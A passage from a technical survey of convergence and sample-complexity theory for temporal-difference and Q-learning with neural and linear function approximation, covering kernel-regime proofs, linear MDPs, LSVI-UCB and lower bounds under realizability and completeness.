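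Sampling noise adds a term of order $\eta^2B^2$, again because of the ball. Summing over $T$ steps with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ then bounds the mean squared error by

$$O\Big(\frac{B^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T} + \frac{B^3}{\sqrt m} + \frac{B^{5/2}}{m^{1/4}}\Big).$$

The last term dominates for large $m$. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.1 takes $10^4$ neurons if $B = 1$ and $10^{14}$ if $B = 10$.

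The final step shows that the error in the values given by $w^*$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error of any function in the ball. On-policy, the ball therefore cannot create a false limit like the one in the two-state chain, but it can still exclude the true value function if $B$ is too small.

### What neural Q-learning needs in addition

For Q-learning, Cai and colleagues add an assumption about the behaviour policy. For some $\nu > 0$ and any two functions $Q_1$, $Q_2$ of the linear model,

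$$\mathbb E\big[(Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a))^2\big] \ge (\gamma+\nu)^2\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(\max_a Q_1(s,a)-\max_a Q_2(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Under the theorem's assumption, Jensen's inequality and stationarity imply that the Bellman operator with the maximum contracts in the weighted norm with factor $\gamma/(\gamma+\nu)$. The theorem therefore in effect assumes the contraction that the maximum had removed. The rest of the proof carries over, with the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

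Cai and colleagues call the assumption strong. It is also harder to satisfy with a wider network, because a rich function class very nearly contains functions that differ only at the least likely action, the case behind the earlier factor $\gamma/\sqrt{b_{\min}}$. The assumption then requires $\gamma < \sqrt{b_{\min}}$, and with $k$ actions $\sqrt{b_{\min}}$ is at most $1/\sqrt k$. For the 18 joystick actions of Atari games, $\gamma$ must therefore be below 0.24, while DQN uses 0.99. A narrow class can satisfy the assumption more easily, but it represents $Q^*$ less well.

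Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks and to data from a single trajectory. Their assumption resembles the one that Melo and colleagues make for linear features. For every difference $u$ between two functions of the linear model, it implies

$$\mathbb E[u(s,a)^2] > \alpha\gamma^2\,\mathbb E\big[\max_a u(s,a)^2\big], \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

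and the same limit on $\gamma$ follows. The mean squared distance to the projected solution falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, plus a width term of order $m^{-1/6}$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a width term of 0.1 requires a million neurons per layer.

A second theorem bounds the distance to $Q^*$, and its last step has a gap. It treats the projected operator as a contraction with factor $\gamma$ at every single state-action pair, although the projection and the maximum have their guarantees in different norms. One can repair the step at a price. Let $f^*$ be the projected solution and $\Pi Q^*$ the best approximation to $Q^*$. Inserting $\Pi Q^*$ between $f^*$ and $Q^*$ and applying the assumption to the first difference gives

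$$\|f^*-\Pi Q^*\|_D \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\alpha^{-1/2}}\,\|\Pi Q^*-Q^*\|_\infty,$$

so the approximation has to be good everywhere, and not only on average.

Xu and Gu choose the radius proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, while the gradient grows as $\sqrt m$, so the linear model's output can move only by a bounded amount, whatever the width. With rewards of size 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $Q^*$ can be as large as 100, and widening the network does not let the model reach that value.

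### Proofs without the ball

Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, removed the ball for on-policy TD and stopped training early instead. They assume that the infinitely wide network can represent the true value function, whose complexity is bounded by $\bar\nu$. Let $t_1$ be the first time that any neuron has moved further than $\lambda/\sqrt m from its initial position. Until $t_1$ the linearisation is accurate, so the usual inequality holds and bounds the sum of all value errors. That sum limits how far the average updates can move any neuron, and a concentration inequality limits how much further noise can move it. Together, these bounds imply that, with high probability, $t_1$ comes after the planned end of training. The theorem does not cover training beyond the planned end.

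The constants in the width formula are enormous. For $\bar\nu = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and inputs with ten coordinates, the formula gives about $2\times10^{20}$ neurons for an average error of 0.4 with probability 80%. Cayci and colleagues also analyse max-norm regularisation, which keeps each neuron in its own ball of radius $R/\sqrt m$. With $R = 2$ and the same accuracy parameter, about seven billion neurons suffice.

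Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024), in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, keep the projection but replace the ReLU with smooth activations such as GELU. The gradient then changes gradually instead of jumping when a neuron switches, and a narrower network is enough. They also reduce the number of samples. The following orders are for a root-mean-square error $e$, without logarithms and beyond any approximation error:

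| Analysis | Restriction on the weights | Width | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, two layers | one ball | $e^{-8}$ | $e^{-4}$ |
| Xu and Gu, deep | one ball per layer | $e^{-12}$ | $e^{-4}$ |
| Cayci and colleagues, two layers | none, early stopping | $e^{-6}$ | $e^{-6}$ |
| Cayci and colleagues, two layers | one small ball per neuron | $e^{-2}$ | $e^{-4}$ |
| Ke and colleagues, deep and smooth | one ball | $e^{-4}$ | $e^{-2}$ |

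Two 2019 analyses, one by Andrea Agazzi and Jianfeng Lu and the other by David Brandfonbrener and Joan Bruna, had already avoided restricting the weights to a ball, but only for finitely many states. Cayci and colleagues object that this approach needs far more neurons than there are states, so one could just use a table instead.

Projection is still in use. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see only noisy observations and remember the last $\ell$ actions and observations. If the influence of older history decays by a factor $1-\rho$ per step, the loss from forgetting it is at most $2r_{\max}(1-\rho)^\ell/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a window of 11 steps brings this bound below 0.1. With two actions and two observations, there are over four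 million such windows, which is a good reason to use a network. The windows do not form a Markov chain, so the on-policy argument has an extra error, which shrinks as the window grows. The proof bounds this error along a single trajectory, but it projects the weights onto a ball around their initial values.

### Whether training stays near the initial weights

In the kernel regime, the features are random and training does not change them. Training finds the best combination of these features but does not learn which aspects of the input matter. The ability to learn this is the usual reason for preferring a deep network to fixed features.

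A network of ordinary size easily leaves the regime. The gradient of the two-layer network has length at most 1, so changing a value by 100 requires moving the weights by at least 100 in total. With 512 hidden neurons, the width of DQN's last hidden layer, the root-mean-square movement per neuron is at least 4.4, while each neuron's weight vector starts with length about 1. Keeping this movement to 0.1 would take a million neurons.

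Other scalings let the features move even at large width. Dividing the output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ means that each neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width to change a value. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that TD in this mean-field regime also reaches a global minimum of the projected Bellman error if the two-layer network is wide enough.

In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how TD changes the hidden layer of a finite-width network. They construct a family of $H$-stage decision processes whose Bellman targets are quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional observation, and let the agent explore at random. One informative TD step on the whole network responds to the quadratic signal $2(d+1)$ times as strongly as a step on the output weights alone, or 22 times as strongly when $d = 10$.

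This is weaker evidence of feature learning than it may seem. The network uses the same $1/\sqrt m$ scaling as the kernel proofs, and the same factor follows from the tangent kernel at initialization. For quadratic functions on the sphere, the hidden layer's part of the kernel is $2d+1$ times as large as the output layer's, so training both layers multiplies the response by $2(d+1)$ compared with training the output layer alone. Training the hidden weights clearly helps, but fixed tangent features account for the size of the improvement.

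The more novel part of the result concerns bootstrapping. Li and colleagues take one gradient step per copy of the target network, and the prediction error still falls as $\exp[-\Omega(K/(Hd))]$ over $K$ updates, up to sampling error, width error, and shifts that affect all actions equally. Each stage has its own network and learns from the next stage, so no network's output feeds back into its own targets. That kind of feedback causes the divergence in the two-state chain.

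When the agent also improves its policy, its training data change as the weights change. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) analyses this for infinitely wide linearised networks in continuous time. Five time-dependent variables describe, up to an error term, how one gradient step changes the distribution of states. The paper does not prove that repeated steps converge.

### Homogeneous networks and reversible chains

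Brandfonbrener and Bruna, in a paper they published in 2020, looked for conditions that exclude the spiral without keeping the weights near their start. One concerns the network. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, since multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^h$, where $h$ is the number of trained layers. Differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $\nabla V\,w = hV$, so the current value vector is always a direction that the parameters can produce. The spiral lacks exactly this property. For on-policy TD it follows that

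$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2 = h\,\langle V,\, T^\pi V - V\rangle_D \le h\,\|V\|_D\,\big(r_{\max} - (1-\gamma)\|V\|_D\big).$$

Whenever the values exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in the weighted norm, the weights shrink. The weights cannot shrink forever, so the values must keep returning to that level or below. This rules out steady divergence, although the values may grow between returns. It does not make the estimates accurate, because the zero function also satisfies the bound.

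The other condition concerns the chain. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$. The matrix $G = D(I-\gamma P)$ is then symmetric, and with $e = V - V^\pi$ the mean flow becomes

$$\dot w = -\nabla V^\top G\,e = -\tfrac12\nabla_w\,(e^\top G\,e).$$

When the policy's Markov chain is reversible, TD is gradient descent for any differentiable network, on an objective that bounds the value error. "Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies" (Ollivier, 2018) shows this. The descent can still end in a poor local minimum unless the network's tangent kernel $\nabla V\nabla V^\top$ stays positive definite.

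Small departures from reversibility do not prevent convergence if the kernel is well conditioned. Let $S$ and $R$ be the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of $G$. The quantity $e^\top S\,e$ falls as long as the ratio of the kernel's largest to its smallest eigenvalue is below $\|Se\|/\|Re\|$ for every $e$. Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove global convergence under a condition of this kind. For the three-state ring at $\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio must be below a bound just under 2. A table has a ratio of 1. The spiral has one parameter for three states, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and the condition fails. The condition is demanding because it requires at least as many parameters as states and nearly equal eigenvalues. Most control tasks are also far from reversible, since transitions such as a pole falling over do not happen in reverse.

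### Layer normalisation in place of a target network

Layer normalisation rescales the activations of a layer, for each input separately, to a fixed mean and variance. Matteo Gallici, Mattie Fellows and colleagues used it in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) to stabilise TD without a target network. The core of the argument fits in one line. Let $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ be the last hidden layer's features at a state-action pair and its successor, scaled to length at most 1. For any direction $v$ of the output weights,

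$$\gamma\,(v^\top\varphi)(v^\top\varphi') - (v^\top\varphi)^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{4}(v^\top\varphi')^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{4}\|v\|^2.$$

When the left side is positive, it pushes the weights outwards. A penalty $\eta > \gamma^2/4$ on the output weights is enough to counter this push, whatever policy generated the data. The same bound covers the maximum over actions, because every action's feature vector has length at most 1. Without normalisation, the features can grow during training until the push exceeds any fixed penalty. For the earlier layers, Gallici and colleagues show that the destabilising terms shrink as the network gets wider.

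As usual, the penalty biases the estimate toward zero. With one state, one action, a feature of 1, a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold penalty of 0.2025 lowers the estimate from 10 to 3.3. This is a worst-case threshold, and a given problem may need a much smaller penalty or none.

Their algorithm, PQN, also drops the replay buffer and collects data from many environments in parallel. Gallici and colleagues report that it trains up to 50 times faster than DQN and performs competitively with more complex methods. The speedup comes mostly from the parallel simulation, which is practical because PQN is stable and doesn't need a large buffer.

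### Whether deep Q-learning diverges in practice

In 2018, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues tested many variants of DQN for divergence on Atari games. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used $\gamma = 0.99$, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if its estimates went above 100. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning targets, in 14% with a target network, and in 10% with both a target network and double Q-learning. Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with the other. The values never grew without limit, and in many runs they came back down.

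Larger networks exceeded the bound more often than smaller ones, although they tended to play better. This is evidence against using the kernel theorems to explain why DQN works. It does not refute the theorems themselves, because they do not cover the data or the scaling of these networks.

The latest kernel experiments test something narrower. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, derive an exact formula for an infinitely wide network that trains on changing batches with a frozen target. On a batch with kernel matrix $K$ and targets $y$, the error after training time $t$ is

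$$Q_t - y = e^{-tK}\,(Q_0 - y).$$

The fitting error on the batch vanishes in the limit because $K$ is positive definite, but it shrinks slowly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue of 0.01, a tenfold reduction takes 230 units of time. In that limit, if the batch contains every successor state with all its actions, repeatedly copying the trained network into the target amounts to tabular value iteration. Otherwise the targets depend on how the kernel extrapolates to state-action pairs outside the batch, and the formula does not bound this extrapolation.

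The formula replaced the network in deep Q-learning in a test on DoorKey, a deterministic grid world where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. The test added rewards for subgoals. The loss jumped whenever new data entered the buffer, then fell back to near zero if the schedule of training times restarted with each batch of new data.

A second experiment used the formula to search for state-action pairs with high predicted values and added them to the replay buffer. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, average scores over 100 episodes were:

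| Learner | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| DQN with a softmax policy | 0.74 | 1.02 |

The standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.22 for the softmax learner, so the ranges overlap. The gain suggests that the kernel's predictions help exploration in this task. The first experiment shows that the formula can fit its own moving targets. No finite network was trained alongside it, so neither result measures how closely a real value network follows the kernel.

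## Coverage, exploration and what the features must represent

The tabular convergence theorem requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. An agent cannot meet this requirement when there are more pairs than it could ever visit. Features can help because a sample at one pair also gives information about pairs the agent has never tried. Whether that information is correct depends on what the features can represent.

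Most results below assume undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a separate Q-function $Q_h$ for each step $h$. The regret after $K$ episodes is the total expected reward the agent has lost by not following the optimal policy from the start.

### From visit counts to the covariance of the data

Many tabular exploration algorithms add a bonus $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ to each estimate of $Q^*(s,a)$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that state-action pair. The average of $n$ noisy targets has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so with a large enough $\beta$ the estimate plus the bonus very likely exceeds $Q^*$. An agent that acts greedily on these overestimates either receives a return close to them or visits a pair whose bonus is still large, and so shrinks that bonus.

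With features, the estimate comes from a regression. Suppose the targets are $y_\tau = x_\tau^\top w^* + \xi_\tau$, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Ridge regression with penalty 1 gives

$$\hat w = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_\tau x_\tau y_\tau, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_\tau x_\tau x_\tau^\top,$$

and its error at a feature vector $x$ is

$$x^\top(\hat w - w^*) = x^\top\Lambda^{-1}\sum_\tau x_\tau\xi_\tau - x^\top\Lambda^{-1}w^*.$$

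The variance of the first term is at most $\sigma^2\,x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most $\|w^*\|\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$. Both are therefore proportional to the length of $x$ in the inverse data covariance, and the bonus becomes

$$\beta\,\|x\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} = \beta\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}.$$

With one-hot features, $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $1 + n(s,a)$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n(s,a)}$, which is the tabular bonus except for the added 1. In general, $1/(x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x)$ acts as an effective count. Suppose the agent has visited pairs with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ a hundred times each. A pair with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ then has an effective count of 101, even if the agent has never tried it. If all the data came from $(1,0)$, the same pair would have an effective count of only 1.6.

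A regret bound also needs the sum of the bonuses over time. In a table, the squared bonuses of a pair with $N$ visits add up to $\beta^2(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N)$, which grows like $\log N$. The elliptical potential lemma replaces this sum. Adding a sample $x$ to the data multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda$ by $1 + x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$. If $\|x\| \le 1$, the number $u = x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$ is at most 1, so $u \le 2\log(1+u)$. Summing over $K$ samples gives

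$$\sum_{k=1}^K x_k^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}x_k \le 2\log\det\Lambda_{K+1} \le 2d\log(1+K/d),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the bonuses themselves add up to at most $\beta\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)}$. The dimension $d$ now stands where the number of state-action pairs stood.

### Linear MDPs and LSVI-UCB

This derivation assumed that the mean of the target is linear in the features. In reinforcement learning the target contains an estimate of the next state's value, so the mean has to be linear for every estimate that the algorithm might use. A linear MDP guarantees this by assumption. Its transition probabilities and rewards have the form

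$$p_h(s'|s,a) = x(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = x(s,a)^\top\theta_h,$$

with unknown $\mu_h$ and $\theta_h$. For any function $V$ of the next state, however irregular,

$$r_h(s,a) + \mathbb E[V(s')] = x(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_h + \sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\Big).$$

One-hot features satisfy the assumption for every finite MDP.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse the algorithm LSVI-UCB, which combines least-squares value iteration with an upper confidence bound. Before each episode it works backwards from step $H$, regresses $r + \max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')$ on the features, and sets

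$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\big\{x(s,a)^\top\hat w_h + \beta\,\|x(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\; H\big\}.$$

It then acts greedily. With $\beta$ of order $dH$, up to logarithms, $Q_h$ is at least $Q_h^*$ at every pair with high probability. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the visited paths, plus a smaller noise term. Each of the $H$ steps contributes about $\beta\sqrt{dK}$, so the regret is

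$$\tilde O\big(dH\cdot H\sqrt{dK}\big) = \tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues write this as $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, with $T = HK$ the number of steps. The number of states does not appear.

The result tolerates a small modelling error. If the transition distributions and rewards are both within $\zeta$ of linear, with the distance between distributions measured in total variation, the extra regret is of order $\zeta dHT$.

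### Why the bonus needs an extra factor of √d

For a fixed value function, the usual noise bound gives a $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt d$. LSVI-UCB needs $dH$ because $Q_{h+1}$ is estimated from the same data as the regression that uses it. Without some restriction on the value function, this dependence could make sample averages very inaccurate. For example, a function equal to 1 at every successor state in the data and 0 elsewhere has a sample average of 1, but in a huge state space its true expectation may be close to 0.

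The algorithm cannot produce such a function, since $d$ weights and a $d\times d$ matrix determine each of its value functions. Jin and colleagues choose a finite net of functions such that every function in this class is close to one in the net, and apply the noise bound to all functions in the net at once. The logarithm of the net's size is of order $d^2$, mostly because of the matrix in the bonus. The squared error bound includes this logarithm, whereas for a fixed function it has only a term of order $d$. With 100 features, the bonus therefore has to be about ten times as large as for a fixed function.

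Tabular proofs can reduce this overhead by splitting the estimate into $V^*$ and a remainder. $V^*$ does not depend on the data, so it needs no covering net, and the remainder shrinks as learning proceeds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) weights the regression by an estimate of the variance of the true value function and rarely updates the value estimate. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, improves the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$ to $\tilde O(d\sqrt{H^3K})$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The first version of the proof in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) had an error in the construction of an over-optimistic value function. The corrected version adopts the rare updates and also reaches the optimal rate.

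For one-hot features over $SA$ state-action pairs, the optimal linear bound is $SA\sqrt{H^3K}$, while the optimal tabular bound is $\sqrt{SA\,H^3K}$. The linear bound is larger because some linear MDPs with $d$ features are harder to learn than any table with $d$ entries.

Regret can grow more slowly if the best action in each state is better than the second best by a margin of at least $\Delta > 0$. In this setting, *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) bounds the expected regret of LSVI-UCB by order $d^3H^5\log T/\Delta$, up to further logarithmic factors. The paper's lower bound for linear MDPs is $dH/\Delta$.

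### Realizability is not enough

A table can represent any $Q^*$, but with features, realizability must be assumed. Three lower bounds show that realizability is not enough for efficient learning, even though it leaves only $d$ numbers to learn.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider features that are nearly perfect. In their binary tree with $H$ levels, one leaf has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, so an agent can only search the leaves. The features approximate the values without helping the search. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a space of $d$ dimensions has room for about $e^{\epsilon^2d/8}$ unit vectors whose inner products are all below $\epsilon$. If each state gets one of these vectors and the parameter is the vector of the rewarded state, the linear function is 1 at that state and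 within $\epsilon$ of zero at the others. For $H = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 28,000 features are enough, but there are more than $5\times10^{14}$ leaves to search. This lower bound on the search holds even if the agent knows all the transitions and the features approximate the Q-function of every policy.

Du and colleagues prove the same for approximately linear transitions when each transition probability is off by at most $\delta$. This is consistent with the robustness of LSVI-UCB, which requires the error to be small in total variation. Total variation sums the errors over all successor states, so tiny errors at $2^{50}$ states can add up to the entire probability mass.

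Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that, with exact linearity, an agent in a fully deterministic problem needs to act suboptimally at most $d$ times. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, show that if the rewards at the last step are random, an agent can need at least $\min(e^{\Omega(d)}, \Omega(2^H))$ samples, even with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. In their construction, the advantage of the best action at the last step is exponentially small, so the result leaves open whether a clear margin would remove the difficulty.

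Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that it does not when the agent has no simulator. Take $m$ unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ whose inner products are at most $1/6$ in absolute value, where $m$ can be about $e^{d/288}$. States and actions both have the numbers 1 to $m$, and one action $a^*$ is secretly the best. Write $c_{ij} = \langle v_i,v_j\rangle + \tfrac13$, which lies between $1/6$ and $1/2$. In state $i$, before the last step:

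- the hidden action $a^*$ pays $c_{ia^*}$ and ends the episode;
- any other action $j \ne i$ pays $-c_{ij}/3$ and leads to state $j$ with probability $c_{ij}$, and otherwise ends the episode;
- action $i$ pays $1/8$ and ends the episode.

The optimal value of a state $j \ne a^*$ is $c_{ja^*} = \langle v_j,v_{a^*}\rangle + \tfrac13$. For an ordinary action $j$ this gives

$$Q^*(i,j) = -\tfrac13c_{ij} + c_{ij}\big(\langle v_j,v_{a^*}\rangle + \tfrac13\big) = \langle c_{ij}v_j,\;v_{a^*}\rangle.$$

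The feature vector $c_{ij}v_j$ does not depend on which action is hidden, and $Q^*$ is exactly linear in the features with parameter $v_{a^*}$. The formula also holds for $j = a^*$, and one extra feature covers action $i$ in state $i$. In every state, the best action's $Q^*$ value is at least $1/24$ higher than that of any other action.

An agent learns about $a^*$ only by taking it or by surviving until the last step, where the rewards depend on $v_{a^*}$. It survives each step with probability at most ½. With 6,000 features there are about a billion actions to try. Until the agent finds $a^*$, the parameter $v_a$ of every untried action $a$ satisfies the Bellman equation at all observed pairs. The covariance bonus for $a^*$ becomes small even if the agent has never taken it, because data from $d$ independent actions make its effective count large.

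With a simulator, the agent could solve this instance quickly by starting in any state at the last step, where $d$ well-chosen rewards determine $v_{a^*}$. More generally, realizability is sufficient when the agent has a simulator and the margin is constant. For tables, the known sample requirements with and without a simulator are nearly the same, so this exponential difference comes from function approximation. Both exact constructions use exponentially many actions, but Weisz, Szepesvári and András György later proved an exponential lower bound with only polynomially many actions in $d$ and $H$.

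### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline, the agent cannot collect more data, so the dataset must provide the coverage. In a table, that means enough samples of every relevant state-action pair. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that the natural counterpart for linear features, a covariance matrix $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ with no small eigenvalue, is not sufficient. This holds even when the Q-function of every policy is linear and the smallest eigenvalue is $1/d$, the largest possible for features of length at most 1.

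Their example has $k = d/2$ ordinary states at each step and one special state. In the ordinary states the two actions have one-hot features. In the special state both actions have the feature vector

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}(e_1+\dots+e_k),$$

where $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the features of the first action in the ordinary states. If that action is worth $u$ in each of them, linearity makes the special state worth $\sqrt k\,u$. The first action leads from every state to the next special state, so the value of the special state grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$ with each step back from the end. The data cover the ordinary states evenly and contain no special state.

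Only the last-step rewards in the data are informative, and these are $\pm1$ with a mean of either 0 or $k^{-H/2}$. The value of the first special state is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $k^H$ samples. With $d = 20$ and $H = 10$, the agent has to distinguish a mean of 0.00001 from 0, which takes about ten billion samples. In a table, the missing entries would be obvious, and an online agent could settle the question in one episode by looking at the reward in a special state.

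Concentrability, a stricter form of coverage, requires that no policy visit any pair, at any step, with more than $C$ times its probability in the data. This rules out missing states of this kind. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that concentrability is still not enough. For $S$ states, any algorithm needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, even with two actions, $C \le 16$, and a class of only two functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. These states create spurious correlations with the reachable ones, and the learner cannot tell the two groups apart.

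The bound rules out a guarantee that is independent of the number of states, which is what function approximation is meant to provide. It does not show that offline learning is hopeless in practice, since $S^{1/3}$ is only 1,000 for a billion states. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers data that a mixture of policies could have produced. The bound is then the smallest of $S^{1/3}$ up to logarithms, an exponential in $C$, and an exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

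### What completeness adds to the proof

Suppose the algorithm works backwards, as LSVI-UCB does but without a bonus, and fits $f_h$ to the target $r + \max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')$. The mean of this target is $Tf_{h+1}$. Under Bellman completeness it is linear in the features whatever $f_{h+1}$ is, so the only errors come from noise and from the ridge penalty. If the data keep these below $e$ at every pair, then

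$$\|f_h - Q_h^*\|_\infty \le \|f_h - Tf_{h+1}\|_\infty + \|Tf_{h+1} - TQ^*_{h+1}\|_\infty \le e + \|f_{h+1} - Q^*_{h+1}\|_\infty.$$

The errors add up to at most $He$ over $H$ steps. This is the tabular argument, which needs only that $T$ is a non-expansion in the maximum norm.

Realizability guarantees a linear target only when $f_{h+1}$ is exactly $Q^*_{h+1}$. For any other $f_{h+1}$, the regression may have to fit a function outside its class, and the fit can enlarge the error. In the offline example, let $u$ be the estimated value of the next special state. The Bellman update is $u$ at the ordinary states and $\rho + u$ at the special one, where $\rho$ is the reward there. The update is linear only if $\rho + u = \sqrt k\,u$, which holds only when $u$ is the true value. The fit turns an error of $e$ in $u$ into an error of $\sqrt k\,e$, so errors multiply from step to step instead of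 adding up. The two remedies Wang and colleagues identify are completeness for the policy under evaluation and data close enough to that policy to keep the product of the amplification factors small.

Adding a useless feature can destroy completeness but not realizability. Take the two-state chain from earlier sections, where A leads to B, B leads back to itself and all rewards are zero. Add a state C that leads back to itself with reward 1, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The true values of A, B and C are $(0, 0, 10)$. With the single feature $(0, 0, 1)$, every representable function has the form $(0, 0, c)$. Its Bellman update is $(0, 0, 1 + 0.9c)$, which has the same form, so completeness holds and value iteration converges to the true values.

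Adding the feature $(1, 2, 0)$, with weight $w$, leaves the true values representable, but the update of $(w, 2w, c)$ is $(1.8w, 1.8w, 1 + 0.9c)$, whose first two entries no longer have the ratio 1 to 2. With equal visits to A and B, repeated least-squares fits diverge as before once a single noisy reward has made $w$ nonzero. Adding $(1, 0, 0)$ as a third feature restores completeness, because the three features can together represent any values for the three states, as a table can.

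Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, regard this as a serious drawback for networks with billions of parameters, where choosing features by hand is hardly possible. They prefer to assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, which remains true when features are added. Their small example shows that this assumption does not imply completeness. Two actions share one feature vector but lead to states with separate features. If a function gives those states different values, its update differs between the two actions, so the update is not linear in the features.

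A linear MDP is complete for every policy. The converse holds under the assumptions of Jin and colleagues, that there are finitely many states and each has at least two actions whose features differ. We can then choose two policies that differ only in state $s_0$, and a linear function whose values for their two choices there differ by 1. The function's Bellman updates under the two policies differ by exactly $p(s_0|s,a)$, so this probability is linear if both updates are. Completeness for the maximum alone is a weaker condition, and most guarantees for learning with a fixed feature class assume it or something close to it. These include guarantees for games, where the value of a matrix game replaces the maximum.

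### Bellman rank

Completeness makes exploration possible for a reason that Nan Jiang and colleagues turned into a more general condition in 2017. Form a matrix with a row for each policy $\pi$ and a column for each candidate function $f$. The entry is the average Bellman error of $f$ at step $h$ on data from $\pi$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[f_h(s,a) - (Tf_{h+1})(s,a)\big].$$

The rank of this matrix is the Bellman rank, in the version where $\pi$ also chooses the action at step $h$. Under linear completeness, $f_h - Tf_{h+1}$ equals $x^\top v_f$ for some vector $v_f$, so each entry is the inner product of $\mathbb E_\pi[x]$ and $v_f$, and the rank is at most $d$. For a table, the rank is at most the number of state-action pairs.

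A low rank limits how often the agent's predictions can be wrong. The agent keeps all candidates that agree with its data and follows the greedy policy of the one that predicts the highest return. The difference between the predicted and the actual return equals the sum of the candidate's average Bellman errors at each step under that policy. If the prediction is correct, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the new data reveal an error and the agent discards the candidate. Once the rows for the policies tried so far span all the rows of the matrix, a candidate with no average error under those policies has none under any policy.

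In the instance with the hidden action, the wrong candidate $v_a$ has a Bellman error at the first step only when the agent takes $a$ or $a^*$. The matrix of these errors, with a row for each first action and a column for each candidate, is therefore diagonal apart from one row, and its rank is close to the number of actions. The Bellman rank is thus exponential in $d$, even though realizability holds with $d$ parameters.

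Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys later measures of this kind. Witness rank applies the idea to models of the transitions, and the Bellman–Eluder dimension counts how many data distributions in a row can each reveal an error that the earlier ones missed. The survey attributes the rate of LSVI-UCB to linear realizability, but the theorem assumes a linear MDP. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) uses a still more general measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the regret of a decision against the information it yields. The coefficient is exponential for linearly realizable problems, which agrees with the lower bounds above.

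### Computation under completeness

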